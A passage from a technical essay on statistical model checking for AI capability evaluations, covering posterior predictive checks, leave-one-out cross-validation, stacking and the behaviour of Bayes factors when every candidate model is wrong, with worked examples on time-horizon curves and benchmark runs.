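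Gelman and colleagues tried this on an insurer's records of deaths among policyholders at each age from 35 to 64. Their model assumed that the death rate rises increasingly fast with age, and that the number of deaths at each age varies randomly around the expected number. The discrepancy gave a p-value of 6.3% and a version based on the best fit gave 10%, neither of which is alarming.

Gelman and colleagues learned more from a graph of nine simulated data sets plotted over the real one, which showed that the simulated death rates were mostly too high at the oldest ages. The recorded rate had stopped rising, going from about 19 per thousand at age 59 to 17 per thousand at age 64. They thought the insurer had very likely screened out some high-risk older people, which would break the assumed pattern in these data even if the pattern held in the general population.

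The model's good fit at other ages made a problem at a few ages less visible in the total discrepancy. Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, had recommended supplementing the overall check with functions of the data that are each sensitive to one assumption. For instance, an experimenter who suspects that laboratory temperature affected the measurements should use a function that measures how the model's errors vary with temperature.

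### Test statistics for capability evaluations

The right statistic to check depends on the conclusion the model has to support. Gelman and colleagues describe models that fit a sample's total badly and estimated the population total poorly, but could estimate the population median very well. Likewise, a success curve might give a sound estimate of the 50% time horizon but a useless one of the 99% horizon.

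Methods from the literature on posterior predictive checks apply directly to AI evaluations, although they were developed for other purposes. Each statistic below tests an assumption in the models of time horizons, capability and trends.

| Test statistic | Assumption tested | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Number of unanimous run sets | Runs are independent once human time is known | Give each task its own difficulty |
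| Pass rate in each band of task lengths | The success curve is logistic | Use a more flexible falling curve |
| Failures on very short tasks | Success approaches 100% as tasks get shorter | Add a ceiling below 100% |
| Agreement between tasks in the same family | Tasks are independent | Add an effect shared by the family |
| Correlation between errors on two benchmarks | One number describes an AI's ability | Add a second ability |
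| Switches between AIs above and below the trend line | Growth is steady and deviations are independent | Let the growth rate change |

**Unanimous run sets.** A run set is all of one AI's attempts at one task, and it is unanimous if every attempt has the same result. If each of $n$ independent runs succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of unanimity is $p^n + (1-p)^n$. For eight runs at 50%, that is 1 in 128. If the success probability instead varies evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks, the average pass rate is still 50%, but the chance of unanimity is 2 in 9. The share of unanimous run sets therefore distinguishes two situations that have the same average pass rate. METR's curve gives all two-hour tasks the same success probability for a given AI, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's unanimous results on about two thirds of tasks near that length.

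A posterior predictive check can compare observed and simulated success rates by task length. If an AI's true success rate were flat for tasks between two and thirty minutes long, METR's curve could not follow that plateau. The observed rates would then tend to be lower than the simulated ones at the short end of that range and higher at the long end. This pattern is more informative than a single p-value because it shows where the model is wrong and in which direction.

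**Failures on very short tasks.** With the values used earlier for Claude Opus 4.6, a 50% horizon of 719 minutes and a slope $\beta$ of 0.6, METR's formula gives a 0.3% chance of failure on a three-second task, or less than one expected failure in 200 runs. An AI could fail more often for reasons unrelated to length, such as a broken tool or a misread instruction. A few such failures can flatten the whole curve, because under maximum likelihood a failure with a predicted probability of 0.3% lowers the log-likelihood by 5.7, compared with 0.7 for a failure at even odds. Flattening the curve raises the predicted probability of these failures, but it also lowers the 80% horizon relative to the 50% horizon. Multiplying the curve by a ceiling slightly below 1 would let the model account for occasional failures without flattening the rest.

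**Agreement within families.** For each pair of tasks in a family, the analyst can multiply the two gaps between observed and expected pass rates, then average over pairs. If tasks are independent, the average should be near zero. A clearly positive average means that an AI that does better than expected on one task tends to do so on similar ones. The curve might still be sound, but the data would contain less information than the model assumes, so the model's error bars would be too narrow. METR's bootstrap already resamples whole families, so this would affect METR's intervals less than those from a Bayesian model with no family effect.

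The two remaining statistics test models that combine many AIs. The first measures whether errors on two coding benchmarks are correlated, which would suggest that coding ability differs from general ability. The second adapts Gelman's count of switches to AIs in order of release. An accelerating trend produces fewer switches because long stretches of AIs fall on the same side of a straight line.

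Gelman and colleagues see no need to adjust for running several checks, because they use them to describe different aspects of a model's fit, not to decide whether to reject it. This reasoning holds only if analysts report every check. Someone who runs twenty and publishes only the most extreme p-value as a verdict has the usual multiple-testing problem. Analysts should also report the size of each misfit, since with enough evaluation runs even a trivial error in the model produces an extreme p-value. For example, "The curve predicts 60% in this band and the AI achieved 52%" is more useful than "p < 0.001".

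### Finding a repair without a rival model

Gelman and colleagues reject Jeffreys's rule of keeping a model until a better one appears. They argue that a consumer can refuse a defective product even if it is the only one on sale, and that a consumer who buys it would still want to know about the defects. Both positions allow astronomers to keep using Newton's laws, but they differ over whether a misfit with no known explanation is a reason to doubt a model. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* gives the example of physics around 1900, when anomalies in Mercury's orbit and the photoelectric effect showed that classical theory had problems before relativity and quantum mechanics existed.

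A failed check can also suggest how to improve the model. Gelman and the political scientist Gary King studied how redrawing electoral districts affects a state legislature's bias towards one party. They began with the usual assumption that redrawing shifts the bias by a constant amount, which implies parallel lines on a graph of bias before and after. When they plotted the data, the line for states that had not redrawn their districts was much steeper. They then let the slopes differ, a model no one had previously proposed as a rival, and concluded that the main effect of redrawing was to reduce bias, whichever party it had favoured.

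In *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models*, Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues (2025) asked people which of several foods was most similar to a target food. Standard models assume that the relative odds of choosing two foods don't depend on which others are on offer. Nobody had a model of similarity choices without that assumption to use in a likelihood-ratio test, so the researchers used a posterior predictive check instead and found strong evidence against the assumption. A mixture of people with different tastes could have caused the same failure, but they ran a second check and found no sign of such a mixture. Interactions between the foods on offer were therefore the more likely cause, and a new model should include them.

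Box gave a hypothetical example of what comparing models can miss. Three models have posterior probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998, but a fourth model, which nobody has thought of, is a thousand times more probable than the other three together. Including it would cut the third model's probability to about 0.001. Checking the third model's errors could reveal that it is inadequate and give clues to the fourth.

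Posterior predictive checks still depend somewhat on alternatives to the model. Gelman concedes that choosing a statistic involves at least an implicit idea of what might be wrong, and every row of the table above lists a suspected fault. A fault that nobody suspects can go unnoticed, although graphs reduce that risk. The practical advantage over a Bayes factor is that an analyst can start with only a suspicion. An analyst who doubts that runs are independent can count unanimous run sets without first specifying a complete model of how the runs depend on each other, with a prior for every parameter.

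If the check fails, Gelman would usually expand the model instead of replacing it. For METR's curve, the expansion could be

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t) + u\big), \qquad u \sim \mathrm{Normal}(0, \tau^2)$$

where each task has its own $u$, which makes it easier or harder than its human time suggests. Setting $\tau = 0$ gives back the original curve. The analyst estimates $\tau$ along with the other parameters and then checks the larger model in turn.

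### Why Bayesian updating is not enough

Gelman and Shalizi claim that model checking lies outside Bayesian updating. Updating redistributes probability among the possibilities in the prior. If the prior covers only one family of models, that family keeps a total probability of 1 whatever the data are. In Gelman's example of 20 outcomes, more outcomes would make the estimated chance of success more precise, but updating would never reveal the streaks.

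Adding "none of the above" to the list of hypotheses doesn't solve this. To update its probability, the analyst would need to know how probable the data are if none of the listed models is true, and nobody can calculate that without specifying the missing models. Gelman and Shalizi conclude that a scientist has to step outside the model and compare its simulations with reality. The p-value is an ordinary posterior probability within the model, but Bayes' rule doesn't justify distrusting the model because of it. Some Bayesians accept the need for these checks but still want to use Bayes factors to rank the candidate models.

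Defenders of this view admit that it has gaps. Gelman assigns probabilities to the values of a parameter but not to separate models, and he has no firm rule for deciding whether a quantity is a parameter or its values stand for separate models. The curvature $k$ in the trend model could be treated either way. Gelman replies that other schools have comparable problems, since no subjective Bayesian can put everything they know into a prior.

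The philosopher Deborah Mayo raised a more practical objection when she asked how large a discrepancy must be before the analyst acts on it. Gelman and Shalizi (2013) acknowledged in *Rejoinder to discussion of ‘Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics’* that they were still struggling with this in their applied work. An evaluator has to set the threshold according to how the result will be used. For example, an error that lowers every AI's time horizon by 20% leaves the doubling time unchanged, but it could matter a great deal to a developer whose safeguards depend on whether one AI has crossed a fixed horizon.

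## The case for scoring predictions on held-out data

A third approach is to fit a model to part of the data and score its predictions of the rest. Its main advocates in Bayesian statistics are Aki Vehtari, Yuling Yao and co-authors including Andrew Gelman. AI researchers routinely use the same idea when they test AIs on examples kept out of training. A held-out score differs from a Bayes factor because each model's parameters are estimated before the scoring starts. It also uses data that had no part in the fit, which a posterior predictive check does not.

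### Leave-one-out cross-validation

The usual target is the expected log predictive density (elpd), the average log probability that a fitted model gives to a new result:

$$\text{elpd} = \int p_{\text{true}}(\tilde y)\,\log p(\tilde y \mid y)\,d\tilde y$$

Nobody knows the true process $p_{\text{true}}$, so analysts use parts of the existing data as a stand-in for new data. Leave-one-out cross-validation removes one observation, fits the model to the others and records the log probability of the one removed. Repeating this for every observation and adding up gives an estimate of the elpd for $n$ new results:

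$$\text{elpd}_{\text{loo}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_{-i})$$

For the AI that passes six of eight attempts at a task, removing a pass leaves five passes and two failures, from which the free model gives the removed pass a probability of 6/9. Removing a failure leaves six passes and one failure, and the free model gives the removed failure a probability of 2/9. The log probabilities of the eight results sum to −5.44, against −5.55 for the fixed model, so the two models nearly tie, as they did with the Bayes factor.

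Bayes factors and leave-one-out scores disagree more when priors are vague. In the acceleration example, widening the prior on the curvature changed which model the Bayes factor favored but barely changed the curvature estimate. A leave-one-out score would hardly change, because the prior affects it only through estimates from the remaining data.

A difference between two scores also has a standard error, because it is a sum of differences at individual observations. *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2018) compares this to a paired test and advises against automatically choosing the higher-scoring model. With a few dozen AIs, the curved trend would score about 2.1 higher than the straight one, with a standard error of about 2.5, so leave-one-out would not settle whether progress is accelerating.

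Refitting a model for each of 1,824 runs would be slow. *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (2015) describes Pareto-smoothed importance sampling, which reweights posterior draws from a single fit to approximate each refit. The approximation can fail if removing one observation changes the posterior a lot, and the software flags such cases.

The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) avoids leaving anything out. It scores the model on the data used to fit it and subtracts a correction for the resulting optimism:

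$$\text{elpd}_{\text{waic}} = \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid y) - \sum_i \text{Var}_{\theta \mid y}\big(\log p(y_i \mid \theta)\big)$$

The correction acts as a count of effective parameters. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) notes that WAIC and leave-one-out cross-validation agree as the data grow.

Analysts can also replace the log score. The Brier score is the squared gap between the predicted probability $p$ and the outcome, counted as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and lower is better. If the true probability is $q$, its expected value is

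$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. Scores with this property, including the log score, are called proper. The Brier score is more forgiving of rare surprises. A failure that a model gave a 0.3% chance costs about eight times as much as a failure at even odds on the log score, but only four times as much on the Brier score. A few broken tools on three-second tasks would therefore have less influence on a comparison of success curves.

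### What to leave out

The choice of what to leave out determines which kind of prediction the score tests.

| Left out | What the model must predict | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| One run | Another attempt at a task the AI has already tried | Accuracy on a fixed benchmark |
| One task, with all its runs | A new task like others in the suite | Generalized accuracy |
| One task family | A new kind of task | Performance on less familiar work |
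| All AIs after some date | Later AIs | A forecast |

Whether we hold out single runs or all of a task's runs can change which model scores better. Suppose an AI usually passes all eight runs of a task or fails all eight, and one model gives each task its own success rate, with a uniform prior, and ignores human time. After seven passes on a task, this model gives an eighth pass a probability of 8/9, so it would predict single runs better than METR's curve. If all eight runs are held out, it gives every task a 50% chance of success, whether the task takes humans three seconds or eight hours, and METR's curve would predict much better.

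*Probabilistic Inference*, a psychology study of how people judge the contents of urns, held out all of one person's data at a time because the goal was to predict new people. This method could not score a model with unrelated parameters for each person, since such a model makes no prediction for anyone new.

Leaving out one task from a family of 16 similar tasks keeps the other 15 in the fit, which can make a model look better at predicting new tasks than it is. Vehtari and colleagues warn that cross-validation fails if the existing data don't represent future data, or if observations remain related in ways the model ignores. They suggest leaving out whole blocks of data, such as groups or periods of time.

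### Stacking

If several models predict well in different places, an analyst can combine them. Bayesian model averaging weights each model by its posterior probability. Stacking instead chooses the weights that give the combined prediction the best held-out score:

$$\max_{w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{k} w_k\, p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_k)$$

where the weights $w_k$ are non-negative and add up to one.

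Suppose model A gives a probability of 0.9 to half of the held-out results and 0.3 to the other half, while model B does the reverse. Each has an average log score of −0.65. An equal mixture gives every result a probability of 0.6 and scores −0.51, better than either model alone. If A scored slightly higher than B, Bayesian model averaging would eventually put nearly all its weight on A, but stacking would still mix the two.

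Yao and colleagues therefore recommend stacking for M-open problems, and their version works with any proper score. But stacking can't make up for every gap in the set of candidate models, because a weighted average cannot reproduce some processes, such as one that adds two random quantities (Yoo, 2018, *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*).

### The marginal likelihood as cross-validation

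Bayes factors are more closely related to cross-validation than this contrast suggests. The marginal likelihood is a product of predictions of each result from the earlier ones, and it is the same whatever order the results are put in. One can therefore average over all orders. Let $S_m$ be the average log probability of one result when the model has $m$ others to learn from. Then

$$\log p(y) = S_0 + S_1 + \dots + S_{n-1}$$

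while the leave-one-out score is $n\,S_{n-1}$. Fong and Holmes (2020) proved an equivalent result in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*: the log marginal likelihood adds up cross-validation scores for held-out sets of every size, from one observation to the whole data set. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) calls it "a bit odd" to hold out as much as the whole data set.

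The two methods therefore differ in how much data a model gets before its predictions are scored. A vague prior mainly worsens $S_0$ and the next few terms, which leave-one-out omits. Those terms matter if evaluators will use the model to predict results for an AI they have barely tested, but much less if the AI already has 1,824 results.

### The Gronau–Wagenmakers exchange

Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018), in *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, object that leave-one-out cannot accumulate strong evidence for a simple theory. One of their examples has the same form as the comparison of the fixed and free models. If exactly half of $n$ attempts succeed and the free model has a uniform prior, the fixed model's leave-one-out log score is higher by $n\log(1 + 1/n)$, which approaches 1 as $n$ grows. As a ratio, this advantage stays below $e$ (about 2.7),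 while the Bayes factor for 10,000 attempts favours the fixed model by about 80 to 1.

The limit exists because the free model is fitted to $n-1$ results before each prediction. Its estimate is so close to 50% that it loses only about $1/n$ per prediction, or about 1 in total.

Another example uses data with no failures to test the law that every attempt succeeds. The prior matters here even with unlimited data. The ratio in favour of the law approaches 2.7 if the free model has a uniform prior, but 148 if it has a prior that favours low success rates. With some priors, further successes even reduce the ratio.

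Vehtari and colleagues accept the mathematics but think it matters little, because the two models make the same predictions once the free model's estimate has settled at 50%. They would usually keep the larger model, provided it has passed its own model checks. They also recommend stacking over converting scores directly into weights, and stacking gives the simple law all the weight in these examples. They concede that an AI that succeeds 99.9% of the time will often pass every test, and that stacking would then put all its weight on the false law that the AI never fails.

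In their 2019 rejoinder, Gronau and Wagenmakers argue that stacking depends on an arbitrary distinction between parameters and models. Suppose 10 of 20 attempts succeed. An analyst could estimate one success rate between 0% and 100%, or divide that range into three models: below 25%, 25% to 75%, and above 75%. With matching priors, Bayesian model averaging gives the same answer either way, including a probability of 0.99 for the middle range.

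Stacking gives the middle model no weight and splits the weight equally between the outer two. Removing one success lowers the middle model's estimate to about 48%, so its prediction of the removed success is slightly worse than a fair coin's 50%. The outer models' estimates stay near 22% and 78%, and these average almost exactly 50% whichever result is removed. The mixture predicts one more attempt well but predicts eight poorly, giving an even split of passes and failures a probability of only about 6%, compared with 27% for a fair coin.

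The objection about weak support for simple laws matters little in capability evaluation, because hardly anyone there believes that a simple law is exactly true. The stacking example is more relevant. Evaluators often want to estimate a parameter, such as a time horizon, and stacking can predict well even when every model in the stack has the wrong parameter values.

### Held-out scores in AI evaluation

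Model comparison is one of three main components of *HiBayES*, the UK AI Security Institute's software package for analysing AI evaluations. In the paper that introduced it, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) used WAIC to compare three models of 11,650 results from GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. They tested four AIs, two of them at several levels of reasoning effort.

For most tasks, success rates were either 0 or 1. A binomial model treats repeated attempts as independent, with a success probability fixed by the AI, the task and the reasoning effort. A beta-binomial model lets that probability vary around its predicted value, which makes it more common for all attempts to succeed or all to fail. The beta-binomial model with reasoning effort had the best WAIC, ahead of the binomial models with and without reasoning effort.

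Luettgau and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning effort matters. But the candidate set had no beta-binomial model without reasoning effort, so the winning model's lead over the simplest model combines the effects of adding reasoning effort and switching to a beta-binomial. WAIC also cannot show whether the winning model produces as many unanimous run sets as the GAIA data contain. A posterior predictive check could show this, but the paper recommends only prior predictive checks and mentions posterior ones just as a convergence test that it does not cover.

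A follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, found that hierarchical Bayesian estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than cluster bootstrap estimates. This stability is useful when runs are expensive, but a misspecified model can also give stable estimates.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) used leave-one-out cross-validation to choose a statistical model for data from a randomised trial. The trial gave 153 novices five laboratory tasks. All of the novices could use the internet, and about half could also use AIs. Few people in either group completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2% with AIs and 6.6% without), so the researchers pooled evidence across tasks in a later Bayesian analysis.

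Two of the four candidate models described success rates for whole tasks, and the other two described individual participants. Only one model in each pair shared information across tasks. The participant-level model that shared information scored best in leave-one-out cross-validation. Under this model, AI access multiplies the success rate on a typical new task by an estimated 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

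The selection's support for that estimate depends on what was left out. Scores for participant-level and task-level models are comparable only if both leave out the same unit. Leaving out one person's result on a task keeps everyone else's results on it, so the score doesn't test predictions for a new task. The pooled estimate depends less on which model was selected because the other three gave broadly similar pooled estimates, although they differed on individual tasks.

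### Good predictions of the wrong quantity

A model can predict held-out data well and still lead to a wrong answer to the evaluator's question. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to estimate how often an AI's answers satisfy users. Dissatisfied users are more likely to leave a rating, so the raw ratings underestimate satisfaction.

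Suppose 5% of answers get a thumbs-up and 10% a thumbs-down. This would happen if a third of users were satisfied and everyone had a 15% chance of leaving a rating. It would also happen if two thirds were satisfied, and satisfied users had a 7.5% chance of leaving a rating while dissatisfied users had a 30% chance. Both explanations predict the same ratings, so collecting more ratings cannot show which is correct.

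Morandi and Viswanathan simulated biased ratings for a public data set in which 62.5% of answers counted as good. Their basic model assumed that satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to rate answers on the same topic, and estimated that 36% were good. Another model used priors under which dissatisfied users respond more often, and estimated 55%. The two models' leave-one-out scores were −134.7 and −133.6, a difference within the standard error.

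The more accurate model was slightly ahead, but the paper reports that the basic model sometimes wins while still missing the true value. The paper also claims that naive use of leave-one-out will on average choose the wrong model in such problems, but a near-tie does not establish that. A posterior predictive check on the ratings would not have solved the problem either, because both models fit the ratings well. Telling them apart requires information from outside the ratings, and the paper recommends testing models on simulated data where the true quality is known.

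### From a ranking to an absolute standard

A leave-one-out score of −133.6 is hard to interpret alone, because the best achievable score depends on how unpredictable the results are. With the Brier score, for example, a perfect model scores 0.25 if every run is truly a coin flip, but a model could score 0.10 and still be missing most of what determines success if all runs in each set have the same outcome. A held-out score therefore only ranks the candidate models unless the analyst compares it with an absolute standard.

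Calibration is one such standard. If a model gives each of 200 held-out runs a 70% chance of success, about 140 should succeed. If only 100 did, that would be a problem even without a rival model for comparison. In 50 repetitions of the feedback simulation, the basic model's 95% intervals never contained the true quality, while the other model's always did.

Matching the overall pass rate on held-out data is weak evidence that a model is right, as it is in posterior predictive checks. Analysts should also check calibration within groups relevant to the claim, such as tasks of similar length.

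## What each method says when every candidate is wrong

In capability evaluations, the candidate statistical models are usually all wrong. Bayes factors, posterior predictive checks and held-out scores can then give very different impressions of the same data. An invented data set small enough to work through by hand shows how this can happen.

### Ten tasks and three models

Suppose an AI makes eight runs at each of ten tasks. It passes every run on four tasks, fails every run on four others, and passes four runs out of eight on the last two. In total it passes 40 of 80 runs. An analyst compares three models of these results:

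- The coin-flip model gives every run a 50% chance of success.
- The shared-rate model gives every run the same unknown chance, with a uniform prior.
- The separate-rates model gives each task its own unknown chance, with a uniform prior on each.

Their marginal likelihoods have exact formulas:

$$p_{\text{coin}} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{80}, \qquad p_{\text{shared}} = \frac{40!\,40!}{81!}, \qquad p_{\text{separate}} = \left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^{8}\left(\tfrac{1}{630}\right)^{2}$$

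The separate-rates model gives each possible number of passes in eight runs a probability of 1/9. Four passes and four failures can occur in 70 equally likely orders, so each set of runs with that split contributes a factor of 1/630 to the model's marginal likelihood.

The Bayes factor favours the coin-flip model over the shared-rate model by a factor of 7.2, because the AI passed exactly half its runs and the shared-rate model's extra parameter does not improve the fit. It favours the separate-rates model over the coin-flip model by a factor of about $7 \times 10^{10}$, far beyond Jeffreys' threshold for decisive evidence.

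The separate-rates model still fails a simple check. Under this model, the chance that all runs on a new task have the same result is 2 in 9. The expected number of such tasks in ten is therefore 2.2, but the data have eight. The chance of eight or more is about 0.0002. An analyst could instead keep the same ten tasks and simulate new runs from their fitted success rates. The expected number is then 4.3 and the chance of eight or more is about 0.01, which is less extreme but still a poor fit.

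This misfit matters if the evaluator wants to know how reliable the AI is. For a task the AI has passed in all eight runs, the separate-rates model gives a 10% chance of failure on the next run. That figure comes largely from the uniform prior, which treats success rates of 60% and 99% as equally likely.

The failed check also suggests a repair. The data have too many unanimous run sets, so the prior should put more weight on success rates near 0 and 1. One such prior is the U-shaped Beta(0.1, 0.1), whose density is proportional to $p^{-0.9}(1-p)^{-0.9}$. Under this prior, the expected number of unanimous run sets is 7.9, and the chance of failure after eight passes drops to 1.2%.

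| Model | Bayes factor against coin-flip | Leave-one-run-out score | Unanimous run sets expected (8 observed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip | 1 | −55.5 | 0.08 |
| Shared-rate | 0.14 | −56.4 | 0.11 |
| Separate-rates | $7 \times 10^{10}$ | −20.5 | 2.2 |
| U-shaped | $7 \times 10^{13}$ | −14.4 | 7.9 |

Held-out scores rank the models in the same order as the Bayes factor. Calibration hints that the separate-rates model is wrong. When the other seven runs on a task all passed, this model gives the held-out run an 8/9 chance of passing. That applies to 32 runs, so the model predicts about 28 passes, but all 32 passed.

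### The closest candidate can be far from the truth

Statisticians measure how wrong a model is by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true process. If $g$ is the true distribution of the data and $f$ is the model's, the divergence is

$$D(g\,\|\,f) = \sum_y g(y)\,\log\frac{g(y)}{f(y)}$$

This is the average log score that an analyst loses by predicting with $f$ instead of $g$. It is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise.

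With independent data and fully specified models, each new task changes the log Bayes factor, on average, by the difference between the two models' divergences per task. Suppose that, in the wider population behind the ten tasks, the AI always solves 40% of tasks, never solves another 40%, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the rest on any run. The coin-flip model's divergence is then 3.4 per task and the separate-rates model's is 0.8. Each new task therefore adds an average of 2.6 to the log Bayes factor, which corresponds to multiplying the Bayes factor by about 13, so ten tasks can produce a factor of tens of billions.

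The remaining 0.8 cancels out of the comparison, but it is large enough that a model matching the true process would beat the separate-rates model by about 3,000 to 1 over ten tasks. With 100 tasks, the Bayes factor between the two wrong models would be far larger, but the separate-rates model would still predict 22 unanimous run sets where the data had about 80.

Within a single misspecified model, the posterior settles, under suitable conditions, on the parameter value closest to the truth as measured by the same divergence. Jewson traces this result to a 1966 paper by Berk. The posterior's width can still be wrong. In the ten-task example, the shared-rate model gives an estimated success rate of 50% with a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points, but treating the ten tasks as a sample from a wider population gives a standard error of about 15 points.

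Convergence to the closest candidate is still useful for some purposes. Rossell and Rubio (2021), in *Additive Bayesian Variable Selection under Censoring and Misspecification*, studied the choice of explanatory variables when all the models are wrong. With enough data, Bayesian selection discards variables that don't improve predictions. Misspecification adds almost no false positives, but it makes real effects much harder to detect. Mukhopadhyay and Bhattacharya (2018), in *Bayes Factor Asymptotics for Variable Selection in the Gaussian Process Framework*, report that, for a flexible class of regression models, Bayes factors converge exponentially fast on the best available set of variables even under misspecification. An evaluator can therefore learn something from a wrong model about whether reasoning effort improves predictions of success, but failing to find an effect is weaker evidence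 than finding one.

### Near-certainty about equally wrong models

If two candidates are equally far from the truth, one might hope for a Bayes factor near 1. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, showed that the opposite happens. In their simplest example a coin is fair, one model puts the chance of heads at 40%, and the other puts it at 60%. With $x$ heads in $n$ tosses and even prior odds, the posterior odds for the 40% model are

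$$\left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^{2x-n}$$

Suppose two models give a coin a 60% and a 40% chance of landing heads. If 510 of 1,000 tosses are heads, heads outnumber tails by 20, and the odds favour the 60% model by 1.5^20, or about 3,300 to 1. Yet 510 heads is an unremarkable result for a fair coin and is no real evidence for either model.

More data makes this worse. Each toss moves the log odds up or down by 0.41, so they follow a random walk. Its typical distance from zero grows with the square root of $n$, while the range of log odds that counts as undecided stays the same. Yang and Zhu calculated that both models keep a probability between 1% and 99% in 27% of data sets at 1,000 tosses, and in 0.9% at a million. In the limit, each model receives probability 1 in half of data sets.

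A posterior predictive check shows that both models fit badly. Under the 60% model, the expected number of heads is 600 with a standard deviation of 15.5, so 510 is nearly six standard deviations too low. Under the 40% model, it is about seven too high. Yang and Zhu acknowledge that predictive checks can assess a model's adequacy, but they don't think this makes the behaviour of the model probabilities acceptable. They consider extreme sensitivity to the assumed model undesirable in any method of inference.

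Making one model slightly better doesn't solve the problem quickly. Changing the 40% model to 42% brings it closer to the truth, so the Bayes factor will eventually favor it. But at 1,000 tosses, the worse model still gets a probability above 99% in 14.8% of data sets, and the chance of this stays above 1% at every sample size from 36 to 11,611. The problem arises when the models err in opposite directions. If the two candidates are 40% and 42%, the Bayes factor easily identifies the better one.

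Yang and Zhu tried to explain why Bayesian analyses in evolutionary biology often give nearly 100% probability to family trees that cannot all be right. They simulated DNA whose mutation rate varied along the sequence, and analysed it with a model that assumed a constant rate. The true tree was among the candidates, but two of its branching points were very close together. A wrong tree got over 99% probability in 3.8% of simulations with 1,000 DNA sites, and in 16.6% of simulations with 10,000 sites.

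In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020) found similar behaviour in published research. One study compared nine versions of a standard model of the economy and gave one of them a probability of 0.99. Oelrich and colleagues resampled the data 1,000 times, in blocks to preserve the time series. In 35% of the resampled data sets, one of the versions got a probability above 0.99, and five different versions did so at least once. The original study had continued its analysis with its base version, although it gave that version a probability of 0.01.

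To explain these swings, Oelrich and colleagues derived the variance of the log Bayes factor between two linear regressions. If both models assume the same noise variance $\sigma^2$ and the true noise variance is $\sigma_*^2$, it is

$$\text{Var}(\log B_{12}) = \frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{\lVert\hat\mu_1-\hat\mu_2\rVert^2}{\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma^2}\right)^2 d$$

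Here $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_2$ are the two models' best approximations to the true averages, and $d$ measures the flexibility that the models don't share. The Bayes factor is therefore unstable if these approximations differ greatly or if $d$ is large. Both terms also grow if the models assume too little noise.

Capability evaluations can have a version of that last problem when a model treats repeated runs as independent. Suppose one run per task would favour the first of two fully specified success curves by 2 to 1. If the AI makes eight runs per task and the runs on each task always have the same result, the extra runs add no information about which curve is better, but the Bayes factor rises to $2^8$, or 256 to 1.

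Oelrich and colleagues mention one remedy, bagging, which averages the posterior over many resampled data sets. For the coin that lands heads 510 times in 1,000, bagging cuts the 60% model's probability from 99.97% to about 73%. The lower figure is more sensible, but it still comes from comparing two models that a posterior predictive check would reject.

### A posterior that moves away from the best candidate

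In the coin example, neither candidate was better than the other. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, set up a problem where one candidate was clearly the best and found that the posterior could still favour much worse ones over a wide range of sample sizes.

They simulated an outcome $Y$ and 50 possible explanatory variables. The candidates were linear regressions using none of the variables, the first one, the first two, and so on up to all 50. Every candidate assumed that the noise had the same variance everywhere. In the correctly specified version of the experiment, the data came from

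$$Y = 0.1\,(X_1 + X_2 + X_3 + X_4) + \varepsilon$$

with a noise variance of 1/40. In the misspecified version, a fair coin decided the type of each data point. Half the points were "easy", with every variable and the outcome exactly zero. The other half followed the same formula with a noise variance of 1/20, which kept the average at 1/40. The best candidate was therefore the same in both versions: the regression with four variables, coefficients of 0.1 and a noise variance of 1/40.

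Standard Bayesian inference did very well in the correctly specified version. With the easy points, it put most of its probability on regressions with far too many variables. It predicted poorly and underestimated the size of its errors. It recovered with enough data, but allowing 100 variables instead of 50 greatly delayed the recovery. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that with infinitely many variables it might never recover, though their simulations cannot prove this. Grünwald and Langford had proved such a result for a more artificial classification problem in their 2004 paper, *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*. In that problem, the best available classifier can have an error rate of 20% while the Bayesian one stays near 36%, no matter how much data it gets.

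The failure comes from averaging over many bad regressions. A regression with too many variables fits some of the noise, so it estimates a low noise variance. At the easy points all the variables are zero, so the uncertain coefficients have no effect and the averaged prediction is very precise. Elsewhere the regressions predict different values, so their average is spread out. The average therefore approximates the uneven noise that no single candidate can represent, and it has a better log score than the best candidate. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression.

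The marginal likelihood works as intended in this experiment, since it rewards good log scores and the averaged prediction has one. But the analyst wanted the right regression coefficients and small squared errors, and a good log score from a mixture of models guarantees neither. Held-out scoring had related difficulties. Grünwald and van Ommen report severe problems with several forms of cross-validation, as well as with BIC.

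Hypercompression is also a sign that something is wrong. If the model and prior were correct, the averaged prediction would have at most an $e^{-K}$ chance of beating a parameter setting drawn from the prior by $K$ or more on the log scale. After about 90 observations, its lead over the best candidate corresponded to a probability below $e^{-30}$, less than one in ten trillion. With real data nobody knows the best candidate, but a much simpler check would be enough here. Half the outcomes are exactly zero, and a model with normal noise almost never produces an exact zero.

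Their remedy is to weaken the influence of the data by raising the likelihood to a power $\eta$, called the learning rate:

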